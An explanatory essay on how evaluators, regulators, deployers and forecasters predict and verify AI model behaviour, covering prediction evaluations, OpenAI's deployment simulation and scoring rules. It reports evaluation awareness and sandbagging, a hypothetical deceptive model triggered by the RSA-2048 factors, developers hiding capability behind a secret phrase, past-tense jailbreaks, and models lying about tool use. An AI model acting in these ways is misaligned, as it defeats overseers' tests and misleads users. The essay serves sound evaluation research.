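# Who Besides Developers and Regulators Can Predict and Verify How AI Models Behave

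## What is predicted, who predicts it and how a prediction is scored

Before a company releases an AI model, someone has to judge how it will behave in use. Most of the evidence for that judgement comes from model evaluations, which are tests run under set conditions. Some measure capabilities (what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for building a weapon), and others measure propensities (what it tends to do, such as rate job applicants differently according to their sex). The model's developer usually runs these tests, and regulators in a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them. Testing organisations, academics, forecasters, the hospitals and banks that buy models, and the public also have reasons to predict a model's behaviour or to check someone else's prediction.

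Testing alone cannot establish how a model will behave after release, because tests cover only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, Chan argues that real-world conditions probably vary too much for anyone to test them all. Models have surprised people after release even when developers tested them extensively. People got round the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-4 shortly after it came out. Researchers discovered only after the release of the earlier GPT-3 that prompting it to write out its reasoning before its answer made it much better at many tasks.

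A claim that a model is safe to release combines a measurement of what the model did in tests with a prediction of what it will do in situations that nobody tested. The prediction depends on generalisation, which is how far behaviour seen in tests carries over to those situations. Chan notes that understanding generalisation requires knowing which conditions the model will meet and how its behaviour under those conditions will differ from the test results.

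### What there is to predict

The narrowest prediction is about a single input, such as whether a model will get a particular task right or refuse a particular request. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presents such predictions as a more practical goal than making AI safe for every input, user and context. A hospital that knew which cases a model would get wrong could keep those cases for its staff. An average test score does not provide that information. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. The model should get roughly 60% of further questions from the same set right, but the score does not identify which ones it will get wrong, and real attackers do not draw their tasks from that set.

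When deciding whether to release a model, the more useful number is often a misbehaviour rate, the share of conversations in which the model does a defined unwanted thing, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool. Rates can be predictable even when single answers are not, much as an insurer can estimate next year's house fires without knowing which houses will burn. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used deployment simulation to forecast such rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations between people and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies was the forecast.

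The capabilities of a model that nobody has built are the hardest to predict, because forecasters cannot run it and have to reason from existing models. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers' safety frameworks do this by relying on precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills that should appear before a dangerous one and so give warning. The warning fails if the dangerous skill appears before the next round of tests, or at the same time as the weaker one. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot reliably forecast what future models will do. They argue from the weakness of the assumptions behind such forecasts and do not count forecasts that went wrong, so they leave open how often the warning would fail in practice.

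On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws in one common class. With better supporting software from a project named Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, and a forecast about the next model will carry the same error if it is based on an underestimate of the current one.

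### Predicting is one job, verifying another

A prediction has to come before the event, and verifying it requires a record of what the model later did. How easily an outsider can get that record depends on what was predicted. If the prediction is about a single input, anyone who can message the model can send that input and read the response. Testers can check a forecast about a future model once the model exists, subject to the Naptime problem. Predictions about how often a model does something are harder for outsiders to verify, because the company that serves the model holds the conversations.

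Williams and colleagues could verify their forecasts because they had OpenAI's own traffic. They fixed the automated grader's instructions before looking at the held-out real conversations, then applied the same instructions to those conversations. If the grader had changed in between, a hit or a miss might have reflected the grader rather than the model. Their check covered only part of the model's use, leaving out business customers, traffic through the programming interface and conversations with file attachments, among other things.

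An outsider without the logs has to trust the developer's count or find a substitute for the logs. Trusting the developer can be a problem. Chan has proposed the prediction evaluation, in which someone must predict a model's results on new evaluations before anyone runs them. Chan warns that a developer that runs the tests itself might adjust the results to fit its predictions.

### Who the outside parties are

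The most obvious reason to involve outsiders is that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists this conflict among the key challenges. Outsiders differ a good deal in what they look at and what they can see.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests models and is neither their developer nor a customer using them. An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. A model can therefore do well in an evaluator's tests while its developer fails an audit for skipping a procedure it had promised to follow. One firm may do both jobs, and its findings in either depend on its level of access, which ranges from sending the model messages to inspecting its internal workings.

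Independent researchers at universities and non-profits choose their own questions but have limited resources. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few outsiders can afford to rebuild one to check how it came to behave as it does. The leading companies also keep internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Forecasters, who estimate how likely future events are, can work without access to a model, but they struggle to find questions precise enough to score.

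A deployer is an organisation that puts someone else's model into use. A bank that runs a model in its customer service can keep every answer, so it can check how often a behaviour occurs in its own use of the model, but not in anyone else's. A user is a person who uses a model and has no role in building or supplying it. Any one user sees very few conversations, but users often find prompts that evaluators never tried. Chan suggests that the predictions of both deployers and users might be worth testing.

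The British AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, but it belongs with the third-party evaluators because it lacks a regulator's legal power over the companies. The UK government ruled out a regulatory role in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which used the body's original name. The paper said the Institute would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. Looking back on its first year in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the Institute described independent evaluation as a way to verify companies' claims and judged the science too young to certify a model as safe.

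*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that under this arrangement the Institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. In September 2026, according to a Politico report the paper cites, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days. A body with a statutory right to the models could at least have demanded them. As part of the state, however, the Institute has the sensitive knowledge needed to test for national-security risks, which private evaluators lack.

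### How to score a prediction

To show skill, a forecaster has to beat a baseline, which is the score a simple rule would get. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a model will succeed at each of 100 tasks and gets 78 right. If the model succeeded at 80 of them, the forecaster has shown no skill, because answering "yes" every time would have scored 80. This is true even though tossing a coin would average only 50. Chan also suggests comparing forecasters with a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it.

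Underestimating a dangerous capability may also do more harm than overestimating it, because the developer may release a model it should have held back. But penalizing underestimates heavily would encourage forecasters to predict danger every time. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind a prediction, or checking whether a forecaster tends to overestimate across many predictions.

Rates need a different measure, because most misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure is 30. The gap is only 0.02 percentage points, but over 10 million conversations it is the difference between 1,000 bad ones and 3,000. Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger rate by the smaller, so this forecast misses by a factor of 3, as would a forecast of 30 when the real figure was 10. To avoid dividing by zero when a behaviour never appears,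 they add half a case to each count and one to the number of conversations.

The obvious baseline for predicting a rate is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. The figures below are invented, and all rates are per 100,000 conversations.

| Behaviour | Old model | Forecast for new model | Observed in new model | Forecast misses by | "Same as last time" misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
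| False claims of having used a tool | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.5× | 3× |
| Unsafe medical advice | 10 | 5 | 9 | 1.8× | 1.1× |
| Insults to the user | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1.6× | 1.25× |

This forecaster correctly predicted every rise and fall, so the directional accuracy is 100%. But assuming no change gave a closer estimate for two of the three behaviours. That assumption is hard to beat when little changes, so a forecaster is useful mainly for predicting larger changes, like the one in the first row.

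Correlation measures whether predicted and real values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose someone predicts that a model will give false information in 2, 5, 20 and 50 of every 100,000 conversations about cooking, law, medicine and history respectively, and the real figures are 20, 50, 200 and 500. The correlation is 1, even though every prediction is ten times too low. These predictions would help an evaluator decide which topics to examine first, but they would badly mislead anyone deciding whether the model was fit to release.

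High correlations are also easy to get when some behaviours are always common and others always rare. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across three model releases, calculated on logarithms, which keeps the few most common behaviours from dominating the result. Comparing their method with a forecast of no change since the last release is far more informative about skill. For GPT-5.4, the one release whose forecasts they fixed before seeing the outcomes, their method beat the no-change forecast on only 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. It won on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

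### Why test results carry over badly

Bengio and colleagues found that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They call this the evaluation gap, and it comes partly from poor tests. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer by a shortcut, so its score overstates the skill being tested.

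Models with similar scores can behave quite differently in use, so better questions would not close the gap. In one study the review describes, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. A second study examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had strong benchmark results and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses among them. Good scores therefore did not rule out unsafe advice, though the figure covers all the interactions and does not show how common such advice was.

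Models also fail in ways that no tester thought of. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

These findings are strong evidence against reading a benchmark score as a forecast. They are weaker evidence against pre-release testing in general, because the warmth study compared only benchmark scores. The deployment simulation results suggest that tests built from real conversations can forecast behaviour better, at least where it has changed a lot from one model to the next.

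Evaluation awareness occurs when a model recognises that it is being tested, and it may behave differently as a result. Predicting a model's behaviour in use from test results assumes that its test behaviour is representative, so evaluation awareness can make those predictions unreliable. The model might behave better than usual in a test for misconduct, or perform below its ability in a test for a dangerous skill. Researchers call the latter sandbagging and have observed it in experiments. Running more tests that the model can recognise repeats the error. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 it became more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

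Models are much less likely to suspect a test when it is realistic. Williams and colleagues found that models identified traditional evaluations as tests far more often than real traffic, but identified replayed real conversations as tests about as rarely as real traffic. Developers can take such conversations from their own logs. Outside evaluators who have to write test prompts by hand are more likely to have their tests recognised, unless they can use a public collection of real conversations.

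## The proposal to test people on predicting evaluation results

In April 2024, Chan proposed testing how well people understand generalisation by showing them one set of a model's results and asking them to predict a second set. Chan reasons that someone who cannot predict how a model will do on further tests probably cannot predict how it will behave in the real world either.

A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. It shows that the predictor understands how behaviour carries over from some tests to others, but both sets of tests may differ from real use in the same way. To test whether that understanding extends to real use, predictors would have to forecast misbehaviour rates there, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI.

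### How the test works

The predictor makes the forecast, the administrator chooses the tests and enforces the rules, and the judge grades the result. Chan's main example is an imagined licensing regime in which developers need a regulator's approval before they release certain high-risk models. The developer is the predictor, and the regulator is both administrator and judge.

The developer first submits its model and the results of its own initial evaluations. The regulator uses these to build a second set, called the test evaluations, which cover the same category of task with more varied inputs. If the initial evaluations measured how much the model helps with one group of chemical weapons, the test evaluations could cover a different group. The regulator might also give the model new tools, such as web search, because users will attach tools that the developer never tried.

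The developer's staff then work in a monitored environment where they cannot run the new tests. The regulator gives them a detailed description of each test, and they predict, "yes" or "no", whether the model will succeed. They might rely on scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training, or on an explanation of how the model does a task. After they submit their predictions, someone runs the tests and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

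A score close to 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand how its model's behaviour generalises. The regulator could then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block release until the developer predicts better. Chan does not settle which response would be appropriate, or when.

The monitored environment prevents a developer from running the tests and reporting the results as predictions. Chan writes that an administrator could also describe the tests only in general terms, share fewer of the initial results, or limit the predictor's time, computing power or contact with the model. Each limit changes what the score measures. A predictor given only a general description has to rely on knowledge of the model, but may also fail by misunderstanding the tests, and Chan notes that small details of the set-up can change a model's results a great deal.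 If the limits are too tight, nobody could predict the results of even a well-understood model.

Chan does not say where to set the limits, and suggests that developers try different ones during their own testing to find out. In a separate paper, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), language models predicted benchmark scores from descriptions of the benchmarks before any experiment was run. They had difficulty predicting exact scores, but their predictions helped identify which benchmarks would be harder. An administrator might therefore learn more by asking predictors to rank the tests by difficulty than by asking for precise scores.

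### Outsiders as predictor, administrator or judge

Deployers and users, Chan's other possible predictors, usually know less than the developer about how it trained the model, so their low scores are harder to interpret. A developer that predicts its own model badly probably does not understand it, but a bank using the model may do badly only because it lacks information the developer could share. The administrator could test for this by giving the developer's documentation to only one of two groups of the bank's staff and comparing their scores.

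The bank is still worth testing because, when it uses a model for customer service, it relies on its own predictions of how the model will handle requests that nobody at the bank has tried. The tests should use similar requests, since people who understand how a model behaves in one use may not understand how it behaves in another.

Cheating is harder to prevent once a model is public, because the bank's staff could open an ordinary account and try the tasks themselves. The administrator would have to supervise the staff as closely as Chan's regulator supervises the developer, or describe the tasks too vaguely for anyone to reconstruct. This is mostly not a problem with an unreleased model, because outsiders can't run it.

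A third-party evaluator could be the administrator. Chan asks whether regulators have the expertise and resources for the job, and a specialist testing organisation may have more of both, including a stock of unpublished tasks. However, the administrator also controls how hard the results are to predict. Almost any predictor will look good if the test evaluations closely resemble the initial ones, so an administrator that depends on the developer for fees has a reason to choose similar ones.

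An outside judge removes the risk that a developer adjusts its results to match its predictions, provided the judge runs the tests or watches someone run them. The judge needs access to the exact version of the model that the predictions were about, with the same tools and settings. Otherwise a prediction may turn out wrong only because the set-up was different.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind any safety claim that relies on evaluations, and that independent experts review the justification for each. One such assumption is that evaluators can accurately forecast what future models will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no track record of doing this, and that there may be few generations of models left to build one. A prediction evaluation would build a record much faster, because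 it produces dozens of scored predictions about a single model. But that record would measure skill at predicting how existing models generalise, which is different from the skill of foreseeing what the next model can do.

### A worked example

Suppose a university team predicts whether an unreleased model will succeed at each of 40 hacking tasks. The figures are invented.

| | Model succeeded | Model failed | Total |
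|---|---|---|---|
| Team predicted success | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Team predicted failure | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The team got 27 of the 40 right, but answering "yes" to everything would have scored 30. The result looks impressive when compared with tossing a coin for each task, which would get at least 27 right only about 2% of the time.

Someone who also says "yes" 25 times but picks the tasks at random is a fairer comparison than the coin. That person would average 22.5 right answers, and the team got 27.

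The team's 15 predictions of failure are the most informative part of its results. They included 6 of the 10 real failures, while 15 random picks would include 3.75 on average, and 6 or more about 9% of the time. The team may therefore have some skill, but 40 tasks are too few to be confident of it. If the proportions stayed the same over 400 tasks, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. The team would still score below "always yes", but its list of likely failures would help anyone deciding where to look more closely.

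The administrator has to choose the simple rule before the tests are run, because picking "always yes" after seeing that the model often succeeded would use information the team never had. The administrator can fairly base the choice on the initial evaluations. If the model succeeded at most of those, "yes" is the natural guess for someone with no further insight.

The share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of a forecaster's usefulness when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. In 1884, for example, Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, 100 of which predicted a tornado, and claimed an accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6%. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, though it would not have warned anyone of a tornado.

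For a dangerous capability such as hacking, the harmful error is predicting failure when the model succeeds. The university team made 9 of these errors and 4 of the opposite kind. With a one-point penalty for every error, the team loses 13 points and always answering "yes" loses 10. If the penalty for underestimating the model is three points, the team loses 31, while always answering "yes" still loses 10 because it never underestimates the model. Under that rule, predictors get a better expected score by answering "yes" whenever the model has more than a 25% chance of success, even if they expect it to fail.

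Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, which would expose a predictor who says "yes" to everything. This makes grading slower and more subjective, and the judge needs people who can tell a sound explanation from one that only sounds plausible. Checking whether predictors consistently overestimate is more objective but takes several rounds of testing.

A simpler option is to ask for probabilities and score them by squared error. If a predictor believes the model has a 40% chance of succeeding, reporting 40% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while exaggerating to 70% raises it to 0.33. Under this rule, predictors always do best by reporting the probability they believe. The regulator can then apply its own caution when it decides about release, for example by treating a 25% chance of a dangerous skill as too high.

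### Whether the exercise is worth running

Chan raises the possibility that testing people's predictions is unnecessary, because a developer that is unsure how far its evaluation results generalise could run more evaluations. If those also suggested that the model was safe, the developer might be justified in releasing it, even if some individual results were surprising.

But extra tests can't cover every situation either, so the developer will still have to extrapolate. If two developers' models both pass 40 further safety tests, and one developer predicted 38 of the passes while the other predicted only 22, the first has better grounds for trusting its judgement about situations that neither has tested. Writing down predictions also takes little extra work if the tests are going to be run anyway. The objection is stronger against the supervised version, since a regulator with a fixed budget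 might learn more by spending the money on tests than on a monitored room.

Chan also questions whether accuracy would vary much between predictors or between models. If nobody can predict evaluation results, a single study would show that, and testing each developer separately would add nothing.

The closest evidence on how well people can predict evaluation results comes from a slightly different task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but that overstates their skill because Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers using the same 45 answers.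 Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search for papers, and it reached 64.4%.

That lead over the majority vote amounts to only seven pairs. The full set of 1,585 pairs gives stronger evidence, with the trained system right 77% of the time and GPT-4.1 without the training little better than chance. So predictors can differ a great deal in accuracy, and practice on past results can produce the difference. It is less clear that experienced teams would differ much from each other, which a regulator comparing developers would need to know. The method of prediction also matters. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that forecasts made without consulting a model beat the model's own predictions of its behaviour.

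Accuracy varies between models and behaviours as well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five small open models to misbehave in one subject and measured how often they misbehaved in others. In one experiment the models learned to give unsafe medical advice and then answered questions about subjects such as cooking and home repairs. The rates in any two subjects followed a simple rule:

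Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. α and β are the intercept and slope of the straight line for that pair of subjects. In an invented example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should give them to about 31% of questions in the new subject. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the rate in the new subject should rise to about 54%.

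Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line on four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The median was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, also differed sharply from the others on one pair of subjects. After training on extreme sports, its β for medical questions was 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Assuming that OLMo would behave like the others would have been wrong there, so it seems worthwhile to check predictions for each model.

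### Whether the skill carries over to deception

The misbehaviour in these experiments was easy to measure, but a deceptive model's would be much harder to detect, because the model would behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it. A year before Chan's proposal, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that catching a capable model that is trying to evade detection might be harder than training a model that does not deceive. Hubinger feared that regulators would settle on a weak standard, such as tests by an outside auditor who sees only the model's behaviour. Once passing those tests counted as being safe, companies would have little reason to look for deception.

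Hubinger proposed understanding-based evaluations, in which a developer has to show that it knows what sort of model it has produced and why its training produced that model. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and developers could meet it by any method. Hubinger wanted these evaluations to accompany behavioural tests, which would still catch many other failures.

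Nobody knows how to prove that a developer understands a model. Hubinger considered several tests, including one in which a developer identifies the parts of a model that produce a behaviour and a tester checks the answer by altering the other parts. A developer could pass this test with the useless answer that every part matters. In a later comment, Hubinger suggested asking developers to explain exactly why each failure had happened. Explaining every past failure would be a high standard, but it would help little if the first serious failure were irreversible.

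Predicting how a model generalises was another candidate, but Hubinger doubted it for two reasons. The first is that skill at predicting ordinary behaviour may not transfer to the behaviour that matters most. Hubinger's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A model could behave perfectly until it sees the factors and then do something harmful. Testers could not trigger this behaviour because they do not have the factors. The post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* adds that such a model would eventually behave badly in use, assuming somebody finds the factors one day. A person making predictions could get every available test right without foreseeing this.

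That particular number is a stand-in for any signal that a model could recognise but testers could not fake, such as convincing evidence that it has escaped human control. The example also shows why Hubinger wanted guarantees about the worst case, since a score of 39 out of 40 is excellent on average but inadequate if the one miss is catastrophic.

Hubinger's other reason is that people can predict well without understanding anything. Someone free to use any method could train a second, similar model and watch what it does. This guess about which method would work best proved accurate three years later. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, took three models, trained each towards one of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Some side effects were unexpected. For example, training a model to be more cooperative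 made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the side effects by measuring how well the predicted order correlated with the real one. Repeating the same training on the other two models gave a correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait, without any training, gave 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned from a description of the experiment without seeing any results, reached about 0.35.

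If a prediction evaluation allowed unlimited computing power, it might mainly reward those who could afford to build a similar model. This would favour developers, since outside predictors rarely have the money or the training data. Chan's cap on computing power would make the contest fairer and push predictors towards insight. Predictions made without insight would still serve many practical purposes. A hospital that wants to know which scans a model will misread can use a prediction from a similar model just as well as one from a theory. A similar model is much less useful for hidden deception, because testers would not know how to trigger the bad behaviour in it either.

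Hubinger has since put more weight on prediction. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) calls for researchers to get better at predicting when training will make a model generalise badly. They would study models deliberately trained to misbehave, where they can check the answer, and apply what they learn to models where they cannot. This still relies on skill transferring between cases, but the cases are more similar than ordinary coding tasks and deception are. I expect the value of a prediction evaluation to depend heavily on how similar the cases are, which no experiment described so far has measured.

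### Predicting the next word

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a far stricter test in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Turner wanted developers to predict those probabilities without running the model. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", a developer might predict that the most likely next token is "unlocked", at 4%, and the second most likely is "achieved", at 1.5%.

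A government would supply several hundred varied prompts, with a new set for every attempt. The developer would pass if its average error, measured in log probabilities, stayed below a fixed limit. On that scale, predicting 4% when the model gives 5% is an error of about 0.22. The developer could not use other AI systems unless it could already predict them to the same standard, which would prevent it from training a similar model and copying its answers.

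An outside party could run this test fairly easily. Almost any text will serve as a prompt, so the administrator needs no secret knowledge of weapons or hacking. Grading is simple arithmetic, though it requires seeing the model's probabilities as well as the text it writes. Passing the test is harder. Turner thought that even a tiny model with 6.3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was probably beyond anyone's ability to predict without serious effort. A government could start with a loose limit and tighten it over time.

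Hubinger objected that the transfer problem remained. If a very capable deceptive model is pretending to be an ordinary predictor of internet text, the best way to forecast its output is to become good at predicting internet text. Those forecasts will fail once the model sees a good opportunity to act against its developers and stops pretending.

Turner replied that knowledge of internet text would improve predictions only up to a point. To reduce their error further, developers would have to model the mechanisms inside the network that produce the probabilities, and would learn something about how it works. Turner also expected developers to begin with weaker models and earn permission to train stronger ones, so the first model they tried to predict would not be a superintelligent deceiver. Still, Turner accepted that different mechanisms might produce the same few hundred sets of probabilities,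 and that passing the test could not by itself show that a model was safe.

Other participants in the discussion pointed out ways that developers could cheat. A developer could train its model to act stupidly unless a prompt began with a secret phrase, and then easily predict the stupid version in front of the government. One participant compared this to the Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests. A developer could also train a model to follow simple word-frequency patterns just closely enough to pass. A harder version of the test would require predictions after someone had switched off or altered parts of the network, when word frequencies would help much less. The administrator would then need access to the model's internal workings.

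Turner withdrew the proposal in March 2024, having stopped believing that the initial training on large amounts of text would produce deceptive models. This change of mind did not resolve the disagreement about transfer.

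## Forecasting a model's behaviour from public conversations

Chan's prediction evaluation grades predictions about further tests, whereas deployment simulation forecasts behaviour in real use. OpenAI developed deployment simulation on private conversations that outsiders cannot access. Its researchers also tried the method on a collection of conversations that anyone can download, and the forecasts were worse than those from private data but still informative.

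### How the simulation works

Suppose a company plans to replace an old model with a new one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real service.
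3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model applies them to the new replies. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

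Users have already written the test prompts, so nobody has to invent them. But the simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how people would have responded to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The forecast also depends on people using the new model much as they used the old one, which they may not do if the new model can do things the old one couldn't.

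### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

The team preregistered its forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests by depositing them in a public archive before looking at the results. It predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. It also predicted that the simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Finally, it predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would turn up in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

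The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already public. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind. But anyone deciding in early March whether to release the model would have had only the first set.

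The simulation did not beat the no-change assumption overall. The p-value was 0.66, so a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast misses by | "Same as last time" misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
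| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate more than tripled between the two models, which someone relying on GPT-5.2's record would not have expected, but the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

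The registered test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases the grader found. This rule gives common behaviours the most weight, and fabricated facts, the most common, had the largest effect on the result. Judging by the scores for individual behaviours, the average would have favoured the simulation without fabricated facts. Dropping a behaviour after seeing the results would be cheating, but a result that depends so heavily on one behaviour is weak evidence in either direction.

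The registered data gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, but the correct figure was 267.7. This error made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes and reported the corrected result, which was less favourable to their own method.

The simulation did better against the challenging prompts, coming closer on 6 of the 9 behaviours they cover (p = 0.047). However, the team had also corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmed. As predicted, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. This finding relies on the audit noticing any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

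The 0.91 correlation between forecast and real rates was calculated from 60 pairs (20 behaviours for each of three releases). Forty of those pairs are for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the team simulated after their release, so only 20 of the forecasts were blind.

The technology news site The Decoder reported that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time. That figure comes from 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. When the forms of dishonesty are included, the simulation's accuracy on changes of that size is 84%.

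### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release and found that their audit would have caught the problem beforehand. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

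To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the simulated service. This difference accounted for most of the error on calculator hacking. If the simulated service had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error on any of the 20 behaviours would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their sampling software differed from ChatGPT's, and report that they have since fixed this.

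OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, gives some support for the repair. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulated and real rates of disallowed content differed by a median factor of 1.2. The comparison did not cover calculator hacking. It also measured only how well the simulation reproduced the behaviour of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting that of a new one.

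Realism is hardest for agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat those tasks on live systems, because it might cause the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Another model then tried to tell which of two records was real. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

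Some of the remaining error may be hard to remove, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain part of this variation. If so, even a perfect simulation of one week's service could miss the next week's rate.

### How often models recognise a test

The simulation's clearest advantage over ordinary tests is that models rarely recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving separate copies of the model complete conversations and asking whether each was real or an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conversations from ordinary tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 5.1% for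 simulated conversations.

Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py, revealed which conversations were tests. In most of the real conversations that the copies mislabelled, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

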